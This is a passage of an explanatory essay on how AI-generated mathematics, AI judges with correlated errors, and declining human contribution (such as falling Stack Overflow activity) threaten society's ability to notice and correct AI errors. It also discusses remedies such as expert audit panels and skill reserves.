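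So someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean has to read the statement. This is usually easy, but sometimes the definitions behind it are very long. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib contains. The kernel also checks only whether a proof is correct, not whether the result matters.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

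On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they solved or made progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems the company had given the model. One manuscript shows that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points exactly one unit apart have different colours. Others give faster methods for multiplying large numbers and matrices. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

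The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, so no proof checker had verified the sign. OpenAI attached an explanation of the flaw to each and revised 14 other manuscripts to repair proofs or correct statements, according to the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026).

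Xena puts the share of manuscripts with Lean code at about 45 percent, while Quanta Magazine says about a third. The presence of Lean code also does not mean that a paper's main theorem has been checked. Of 290 theorems that came with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is meant to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper, which Xena still considers impressive. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered every main result, but readers could easily assume that it did.

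Even running the code can be hard. When Anthropic formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, it asked Buzzard to look at the 13 million lines of code. His computer ran out of memory, and he would not vouch for anything until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores, on which the code compiled. By mid-November, nobody had systematically run the full set of tests that Xena recommends on the OpenAI papers, although Buzzard had no reason to expect them to fail.

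### Thurston and the field he emptied

Most of these difficulties are practical, and better tools will probably reduce them. But a 1994 argument by the geometer and Fields medalist William Thurston applies even to a perfectly checked proof. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, he argued that mathematicians succeed when people come to understand mathematics better, and that theorems and proofs are a means to that understanding.

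Thurston drew on his experience in the 1970s working on foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. He proved one major theorem after another, and within a few years other mathematicians were leaving the subject. Some advised their students to avoid it because they thought he was using up its problems. He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers assumed a great deal of background that he had picked up in conversation and never written down, so newcomers could not follow them. He had also believed that his colleagues wanted answers, but came to think they wanted to understand the subject for themselves.

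Thurston concluded that a field's knowledge lies mainly in the minds of the people working in it and in their contacts with one another. Papers supported this knowledge, but "the written documents were not really primary." Two specialists at a blackboard could use gestures and rough sketches to explain in minutes what might take an hour in a lecture and days to extract from a paper. This is close to Polanyi's view of the workshop. When Thurston turned to another area of geometry, he gave lectures, circulated notes and left many of the theorems for others to prove, and that area grew.

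In his essay, Thurston also anticipated the present argument about machines. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had used a long computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Many mathematicians were unhappy with the proof. Thurston thought they wanted to know why four colours were enough, and that their unhappiness had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness, which Lean can remove.

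The foliations story is one man's recollection, and fields go out of fashion for many reasons. But OpenAI's release can also fairly be described as a burst of results in papers that outsiders found very hard to read.

### The enormous theorem

The classification of finite simple groups shows what happens to a subject when its main problem appears to be solved. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite groups break down into simple groups, much as whole numbers break down into primes. The classification lists every finite simple group. It has 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions, the largest of which, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

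The hard part is proving that nothing is missing from the list. About 100 mathematicians did this in more than 500 articles totalling roughly 15,000 pages, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). They announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but it had a gap that was filled only in 2004, with another 1,221 pages. Few students entered a field that seemed finished, and those who knew how the parts of the proof fitted together were growing old.

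Daniel Gorenstein, who had coordinated much of the work, therefore set out with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon to write a second, shorter account in a single series of books. Gorenstein died in 1992, before the first volume appeared. Lyons and Solomon carried on, later with a younger group theorist, Inna Capdeboscq, and the tenth volume came out in 2023, with more still to come. They were doing for group theory roughly what an elderly speaker does for a language by writing its grammar, except that they could expect readers with years of mathematical training.

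In October 2026 the start-up Axiom released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents, which wrote 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. At 40 lines to a page, the code would fill about a million pages, roughly 70 times as many as the first proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* that the agents worked from the first proof.

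Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. The worst concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that helps show the list is complete. Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, explains that the 1986 proof relied on an assertion that has counterexamples. The theorem was true, but specialists had accepted a faulty proof for forty years. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) reports that Lyons and Solomon worked with Axiom on the repair, a new theorem built on a theory Solomon published in 1976.

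This is strong evidence for machine checking, since a whole community of experts had missed an important error. The error would not have much surprised Thurston, who had remarked that computer programs have to meet a far higher standard of correctness than published proofs, and that mathematicians rely more on their sense of how the ideas fit together than on checking each line. In this case, that sense was right about the theorem. The repair also came while two of the people who knew the subject best were still available, and it is hard to say how the agents would have managed without them or without Solomon's theory.

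People still need to check the statement itself, which depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the 26 exceptional groups. Most of these definitions are not in Mathlib. By November Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. If a definition had accidentally left out one of the exceptions, the list would have been incomplete and no proof could have succeeded. But a definition that let in too many groups would have made the proof easier, so a successful proof does not rule out that mistake. Someone who knows the exceptional groups well could manage to read the definitions, but few people have that knowledge.

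### Solving problems as a stand-in for understanding

In September 2026, a month before OpenAI's release, 25 Fields Medalists, including Terence Tao, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding.

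Solving a famous problem used to be a good test of understanding. Nobody could prove a theorem that others had failed to prove for fifty years without having some new idea, and colleagues could learn that idea by asking. An AI model can now solve such a problem and produce a paper that nobody has understood.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) had taken a similar position earlier in the year. It came out of a workshop in the Netherlands, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. The Fields medallist Peter Scholze called it "a wonderful declaration" (Universiteit Leiden, 2026). In *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, Harris (2026), who helped write the declaration, describes the subject's primary goal as expanding human understanding and blames industry publicity for distorting this. After OpenAI's release, a campaign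 group of professional mathematicians urged colleagues to stop working with the company, and Tao shared its statement. The group said that no mathematician had asked for this work and that publishing 700 documents at once was a display of power. OpenAI replied that it welcomed corrections.

The effect on beginners may be the most serious. A doctoral student usually starts with a small open problem that the supervisor thinks is within reach, and learns the field by being stuck on it for months. OpenAI's model made progress on about 9 percent of the problems it was given. Many of those were well-known questions that experts had failed to answer, so a model that strong could probably solve a large share of the problems suitable for a beginner. A student could then finish a thesis without ever being stuck, which would be never-skilling. Or the student might read the news and choose another subject,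 as Thurston's colleagues advised their students to do.

Formalisation had been another way for newcomers to enter mathematics. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that a mathematician using Lean could act as a programme manager, setting out the structure of a project while people around the world "fill the holes." Buzzard had been leading a project of this kind on Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic's agents finished their own formalisation in 11 days. By November the company could do the same job in 30 hours. Volunteers had learned Lean and some number theory by filling holes, and they will now have fewer to fill.

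### Asking for a better explanation

Several replies to the medallists point out that the same models can also explain. Even experts found most of the OpenAI papers hard to read, according to comments that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mathstodon. Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers cannot solve even approximately in a reasonable time, and got one. The commentator wondered why OpenAI had not done this itself. The same comments include a prediction that people will eventually read the proofs, fix them where necessary and write enlightening accounts, though this will take time.

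This seems a good answer to the complaint about unreadable papers, but it only partly answers the worry about students. Readers can feel they have understood a clear explanation and still be unable to do the next problem, as happened to the Turkish pupils with an ordinary chatbot when they took their test.

Some mathematicians already use the tools on their own research. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes using AI to formalise and improve his papers, and gives instructions that anyone with a subscription to a leading model can follow. Taylor already knows what his theorems are supposed to say, so he is well placed to notice if a formal statement is wrong, and he learns from any gap that Lean exposes. A researcher who gets both the theorem and the proof from a model lacks both advantages.

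In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven experts in formal proof, including Avigad and Buzzard, are generally optimistic about AI. They think a coordinated effort to formalise mathematics could greatly expand what people can explore and discover. They are also deeply concerned by calls to do this as fast as possible, because they expect that rushing would more likely cause lasting damage than merely waste resources.

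In many countries, doctoral candidates must defend their thesis orally, and this still tests a mathematics student's understanding when the student has used AI. Examiners can ask why a step is true or what happens if an assumption fails, and a candidate who has a checked proof but does not understand it will struggle to answer. The test depends on examiners who understand the proof well enough to ask such questions. For the classification of finite simple groups, those people are already few and ageing.

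## Whether society can still notice and correct AI errors

Correcting any AI error requires someone with a standard for judging the output that did not come from the AI. An examiner who questions a doctoral candidate about a machine-made proof, for example, needs an independent understanding of it. That person must also look at the output, recognise the fault and have the power to get it fixed. Tens of thousands of Greenlanders could have recognised the nonsense on the Greenlandic Wikipedia, but hardly any of them looked at it. The fishermen who tried to warn the Royal Majesty by radio could see that something was wrong but had no power to change the ship's course.

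Chatbots have made errors harder to correct. Someone who finds a mistake on Wikipedia can correct it for every later reader, but a chatbot user can usually correct only their own copy of an answer, and the next person to ask may get the same mistake.

### A hundred readers or one

Suppose each reader of a document has a one in five chance of reading a faulty passage closely. A close reader has an even chance of recognising the fault, and a reader who recognises it has an even chance of getting it corrected. Each reader then catches the error with probability 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If n people read the document independently, the chance that at least one of them catches the error is

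1 − 0.95^n

If each competent reader independently has a 5 percent chance of noticing an error, the chance that at least one of them notices it is 40 percent with ten readers and 99 percent with 100. A community could therefore shrink from 200 competent readers to 100 with almost no increase in unnoticed errors, but if it shrank from 100 to ten, about 60 percent of errors would go unnoticed.

A more accurate AI can leave more errors uncorrected if fewer competent people check its output. Suppose a system makes 10,000 errors a year, 100 competent people read each faulty passage, and each reader independently has a 5% chance of noticing the error. About 59 errors go unnoticed. If a new version makes only 1,000 errors, but people trust it so much that only ten competent readers check each passage, about 600 go unnoticed.

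The formula also assumes that readers miss errors independently, which they won't if they all learned the subject from the system they are checking. Suppose the system has taught its readers half of its own errors, which therefore look right to everyone, and each reader catches each of the others with probability 0.1. Each reader still catches 5 percent of all errors on average, as before. But 100 readers together now catch only about half of the errors, and adding more readers can't raise that share above half.

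Readers who learned before the system arrived are probably better at catching its errors, though long experience did not always protect readers in the German mammogram experiment. So far, few studies have compared people who trained with a system to people who trained without it, and those studies are small.

### AI models that check other AI models

Developers increasingly have one AI model review another's work. Models read quickly and cheaply, so an output could again have a hundred reviewers, but having many reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes.

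*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Some of this is unsurprising, because a well-written wrong option tempts people too. But the more accurate two models were, the more often their wrong answers matched, even when they came from different companies. When one model marked the others, it scored weaker models too high because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself.

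Newer models have the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses to a prompt and compared their choices with reference answers. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges carry as much information as this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an error correlation of 0.21, which made them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and by the same formula any number of such judges would be equivalent to at most 1.8. The true correlation may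 be lower, because some of the reference answers are probably wrong, and judges who all answered those questions correctly would be counted as making the same error.

Choosing AI judges from different companies hardly made their errors more independent. Mixing strong and weak models helped more, since the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. But small models are often wrong, and the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority of the three best models. On a second set of examples, about safety, the mixed panel did best.

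Different kinds of AI can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares how ordinary language models and cheaper, faster systems built for making decisions grade work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision system's confident errors. The paper doesn't establish why, but one possible reason it lists is that the human graders followed conventions they never wrote down.

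A second model is still worth having. It will probably catch random slips, such as a misread number, because two models seldom make the same one. It is much less likely to catch a misconception that both models learned from the same texts.

### How shared knowledge could collapse

How many people have independent standards depends on whether people keep learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) presents a mathematical model of what happens to learning when AI advice becomes very good.

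In the model, a good decision needs general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor has to know how diseases work and what is wrong with this patient. Each kind of knowledge is worth more when the other is present, and knowledge of the case is worth nothing alone. People who work to understand their own case also add a little to the shared knowledge as a by-product. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug mainly wants a working system, but a written account of the fix helps many others. Nobody makes the effort in order to add to the shared knowledge, because one person's contribution is too small.

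The stock needs constant renewal because the world changes, as when new diseases appear. If X measures how precise the shared knowledge is, then in the next period

1 / X_next = 1 / (X + c) + d

where c is what this period's learners add and d is how much the world changes. With X = 1, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1/2 + 0.5 = 1, so the stock stays at 1.

AI advice about the particular case reduces c, because it gives people most of what they would have learned through their own effort. Suppose c halves to 0.5. The stock falls to 0.86 in the next period, and if learners kept adding 0.5, it would settle at about 0.78. But general knowledge makes learning about a case worthwhile, so as the stock falls, people learn less, c shrinks again, and the stock falls further.

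Whether X stops shrinking depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort changes when its reward changes by 1 percent. X stops shrinking if the elasticity is below 4 but shrinks towards zero if it is above 4. When X is already small, the loss caused by the changing world is proportional to X², so halving X cuts the loss to a quarter. The reward for effort is proportional to √X. With an elasticity of 2, halving X therefore halves effort, which is still enough to make up for the smaller loss. With an elasticity of 6, halving X cuts effort to an eighth, which is not enough.

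When the elasticity is below 4, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge without wiping it out. When it is above 4, the outcome depends on whether the AI's accuracy exceeds a critical level. Below that level, a community keeps its general knowledge if it starts with enough, and otherwise loses all of it. Above that level, every community ends up with no general knowledge, however much it had at the start. Its members still receive excellent advice about their own cases but cannot use it.

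MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) concludes that people gain from moderately accurate AI advice, but that improving its accuracy beyond a "sweet spot" leaves them worse off in the long run. The paper recommends suspending AI advice until people have rebuilt the stock of collective knowledge, then allowing it again with enough random noise to keep its accuracy at the best level. Rules that require years of training also help, because they make people's effort less responsive to incentives.

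The other remedy is to find better ways to pool what people learn, such as forums, professional networks and open archives. In the model this always helps, but it is a weak defence against improving AI. For a very large community, the level of AI accuracy it can survive grows only with the logarithm of its size, so each tenfold increase in size adds the same amount. Pooling everything through one AI system may even do harm. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which presents a companion model, finds that replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people's beliefs less accurate on at least one subject.

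In the collapse model, people know exactly how accurate the AI is and give its advice the right weight, so the model leaves out automation bias and unnoticed errors. Including them would presumably make the outcome worse, since people also use general knowledge to recognise a bad recommendation.

### What the critics say

The people in the model are all alike, and each makes decisions in only one period. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that real communities include senior specialists who teach and correct others because their reputations and their apprentices' success depend on it. An AI system that saves beginners effort does not remove that motive. Robbins compares these specialists to grandmothers, who keep providing for the group after they can no longer have children. Even a few such specialists would add to the stock of knowledge in every period, and a stock with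 a steady inflow cannot fall to zero.

The mathematics supports Robbins, because Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same result for a steady inflow of knowledge that AI generates itself. But the stock of knowledge could still settle at a very low level. Seniors also have to be trained, and in Ide's model, which does have overlapping generations, the damage passes from one generation to the next.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, raise several other objections. People have worried about new tools since Plato's Socrates warned that writing would weaken memory, and most of the alarms proved wrong. This is a fair reason to be cautious about new alarms, though they concede that writing stored reasoning, whereas AI can replace it. They also note that AI can add to general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures. The original paper allows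 for this and finds that better AI advice still shrinks the stock of general knowledge unless the AI's own contribution is large. In mathematics, that contribution may already be large enough.

The most damaging objection is that nobody has measured the elasticity, which is how strongly people's effort to learn responds to the reward for learning. At a value of 4, a 10 percent fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third, so a complete collapse requires people to give up learning quite readily. Teenagers with homework might, but doctors and lawyers probably would not, because they could lose their licences or be sued. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to differ widely between fields, and propose estimating it from workplaces that introduce AI at different times.

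They also doubt that anyone would carry out the main remedy. No company wants to make its product worse, and a country that acted alone would fall behind. Limits within a single profession look more feasible, since it may already have rules about who can give advice and how.

The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, thinks that some British skilled trades have already collapsed, without AI being a cause. Employers have little reason to train workers who can easily take their skills elsewhere. Fetzer wants public institutions that reward people for checking claims.

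Two other papers raise a similar concern. Baumann and Akçay (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse*, model people who can do a task themselves, leave it to AI or not do it at all, while the AI gets worse from training on its own output. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) starts from a puzzle that the anthropologist Alan Rogers described in 1988: copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but copiers don't notice when the world changes, so a population full of them can end up no better off than one that never copied. The paper describes research in which people who copy from AI avoid this problem if they learn for themselves whenever a copy fails. This works only if they can tell that a copy has failed and are still able to learn.

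### Stack Overflow

The most direct evidence on public contributions comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers ask questions and strangers answer, comment and vote. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) counts 207,169 new questions in March 2014, the busiest month; 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out; and 969 in September 2026. These counts exclude deleted questions, so they change over time. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* reported 1,442 for July 2026, but by late October that count was 1,175. Moderators have had longer to delete old questions than new ones, so the true fall in new questions since 2014 is probably a little steeper.

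Nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT, and many users blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were rude to beginners. To separate the effect of AI from such causes, *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?* (2023) compares the site with its Russian and Chinese counterparts and with mathematics forums, for which ChatGPT was a poorer substitute. It estimates that ChatGPT reduced posting by 15.6 percent in the first months. Later work by the same group put the decline at 25 percent within six months, according to *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026). AI therefore very probably caused the early drop. AI's share of the near-total collapse since then is harder to estimate, because so few programmers now work without it that a comparison group is hard to find.

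The easiest questions declined first. In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to sort a sample of questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's release, the share of advanced questions rose from 15 percent to 53.8 percent, while the share of basic questions fell from about a third to 6.7 percent. Basic questions declined mainly in popular topics, on which AI models had plenty of training data.

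If those shares held for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell from about 16,000 in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, even though their share rose. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* reports that in the first months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4 percent, while questions that combined topics in new ways rose by 3.9 percent. That increase cannot have lasted, because it added 1,672 questions a month and the whole site now receives fewer than that.

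The loss of newcomers may matter more than the loss of questions, because many experts on such sites began by asking something basic. SmarterArticles' *When Nobody Asks the Basic Question* (2026) describes a study of seven Stack Exchange communities by Junlei Du and colleagues at Beijing Normal University. On the sites where AI answers best, the share of newcomers still active after a year fell by close to half, while the committed regulars hardly changed. By contrast, Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland studied 24,304 contributors to Stack Overflow itself and found that the users with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). The studies covered different sites and periods, so both findings may be right.

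Unlike a chatbot's answer, an old Stack Overflow answer had a date, votes and comments, and a comment might warn that the solution stopped working in version 3. KIberblick points out that five members of a team may now ask the same question privately and get five slightly different answers. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow responded to reports of its death by saying that developers still visit to check what AI tells them. With so few new questions, they must mostly be checking it against old answers, which will be useful only until the software changes.

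This supports one part of the collapse model, since people have largely stopped adding to a shared stock of knowledge that AI draws on. It does not show that programmers know less. Some of the reasoning has probably moved to private chats and company documents. AI models have also kept improving at programming while contributions to the site fell. Code is easy to test by running it, so developers can train models on programs the models wrote themselves.

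### How few experts would be enough

Most people have never been able to check most of what they rely on. Airline passengers, for example, rely on engineers, instruments and accident records to identify unsafe engines. Similar checks could work for AI without a return to apprenticeship. Tests can expose errors in a program, the proof checker Lean rejects faulty proofs, and cancers that women find between screenings can reveal what screening software missed.

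Paid experts are also much better at catching errors than casual readers. If a careful specialist has a 50 percent chance of catching an error, seven independent specialists will catch 99 percent of errors, as many as the hundred casual readers. They can also check a sample instead of reading everything. If 2 percent of a system's answers are wrong, a random sample of 150 has a 95 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, whether the system gives a million answers a day or a billion.

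A few trusted human judgments can also improve AI reviewers. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of examples with reliable answers to measure how accurate each AI judge is and which mistakes the judges share. In some of their tests, 100 examples were enough. A corps of 300 experts with 30-year careers would need only ten recruits a year to maintain its size.

For many subjects, having a panel of 300 experts check samples of AI answers is probably the right approach, and it would cost far less than keeping a whole profession in practice. It works less well for rare errors. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one answer in 100,000, the experts would need to check about 300,000 answers. Some outcomes also arrive too late to help, since an adenoma that a doctor misses today may take ten years to become a cancer. Other errors can't be measured at all, because no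 instrument detects that a sentence sounds wrong to a Gaelic speaker. Where a community sets the standard, 300 experts who talked mainly to one another might gradually develop their own.

Training the ten recruits could be the hardest part. Experts have usually come from a much larger group of people doing the ordinary work that AI takes over. The corps would have to run its own training with real cases, and would probably have to admit far more than ten people to find ten good ones. Its members would also need authority. Robbins proposes permanent posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for senior practitioners who would audit AI output and have the power to turn the failures they find into new standards and training data. If they lack that power, the company that runs a system can ignore the errors they report.

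### Keeping skill in reserve

A small number of people in a few places can keep the skills needed to check AI, but the skills needed in an emergency have to be available wherever it happens. If an enemy jams satellite navigation, for example, every ship needs someone on board who can find its position another way.

The usual proposal is to schedule regular practice without AI, but work done during that practice would be worse. Based on the pooled colonoscopy trials, if a hospital switched off its detection software for one examination in ten, about eight patients in 1,000 would go home with an adenoma that the software would have helped find. Most of these adenomas would be small and harmless, but the patients would be taking a risk for the benefit of others. The conflicting Polish and Japanese results leave it uncertain whether such practice would even preserve the skill.

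There are safer ways to practise catching AI errors. Radiologists can record their own judgment before they see the software's, so they still get its help but lose much of the time it would have saved. Trainees can work through old cases with known answers. Managers can also plant errors to check whether people are still looking, as airports do when they insert images of weapons into X-ray pictures of bags. The airport learns how alert inspectors are from the fakes they miss, without endangering passengers.

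In some jobs, practicing without AI may not hurt performance, since Alibaba's best support agents did better without their AI assistant. Employers can identify such workers only by measuring their work with and without the tool.

Suspending AI advice for everyone, as the collapse model recommends, would be by far the most harmful way to give people practice. Patients, students and programmers would all lose good advice until the stock of knowledge recovered, and nobody could predict how long that would take without knowing the elasticity. Having a rotating minority work without AI would test the same idea while depriving far fewer people of good advice.

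Firms will probably keep too few practised people in reserve, because rivals can hire them away. A government or professional body could pay for the reserve by ordering work, as the shrine at Ise orders a new building every twenty years. It might commission human translations each year, or hand audits of a sample of tax returns. Someone has to need the work and complain when it is bad. Otherwise the people in the reserve are likely to treat their practice as the accountants treated their optional training sessions.
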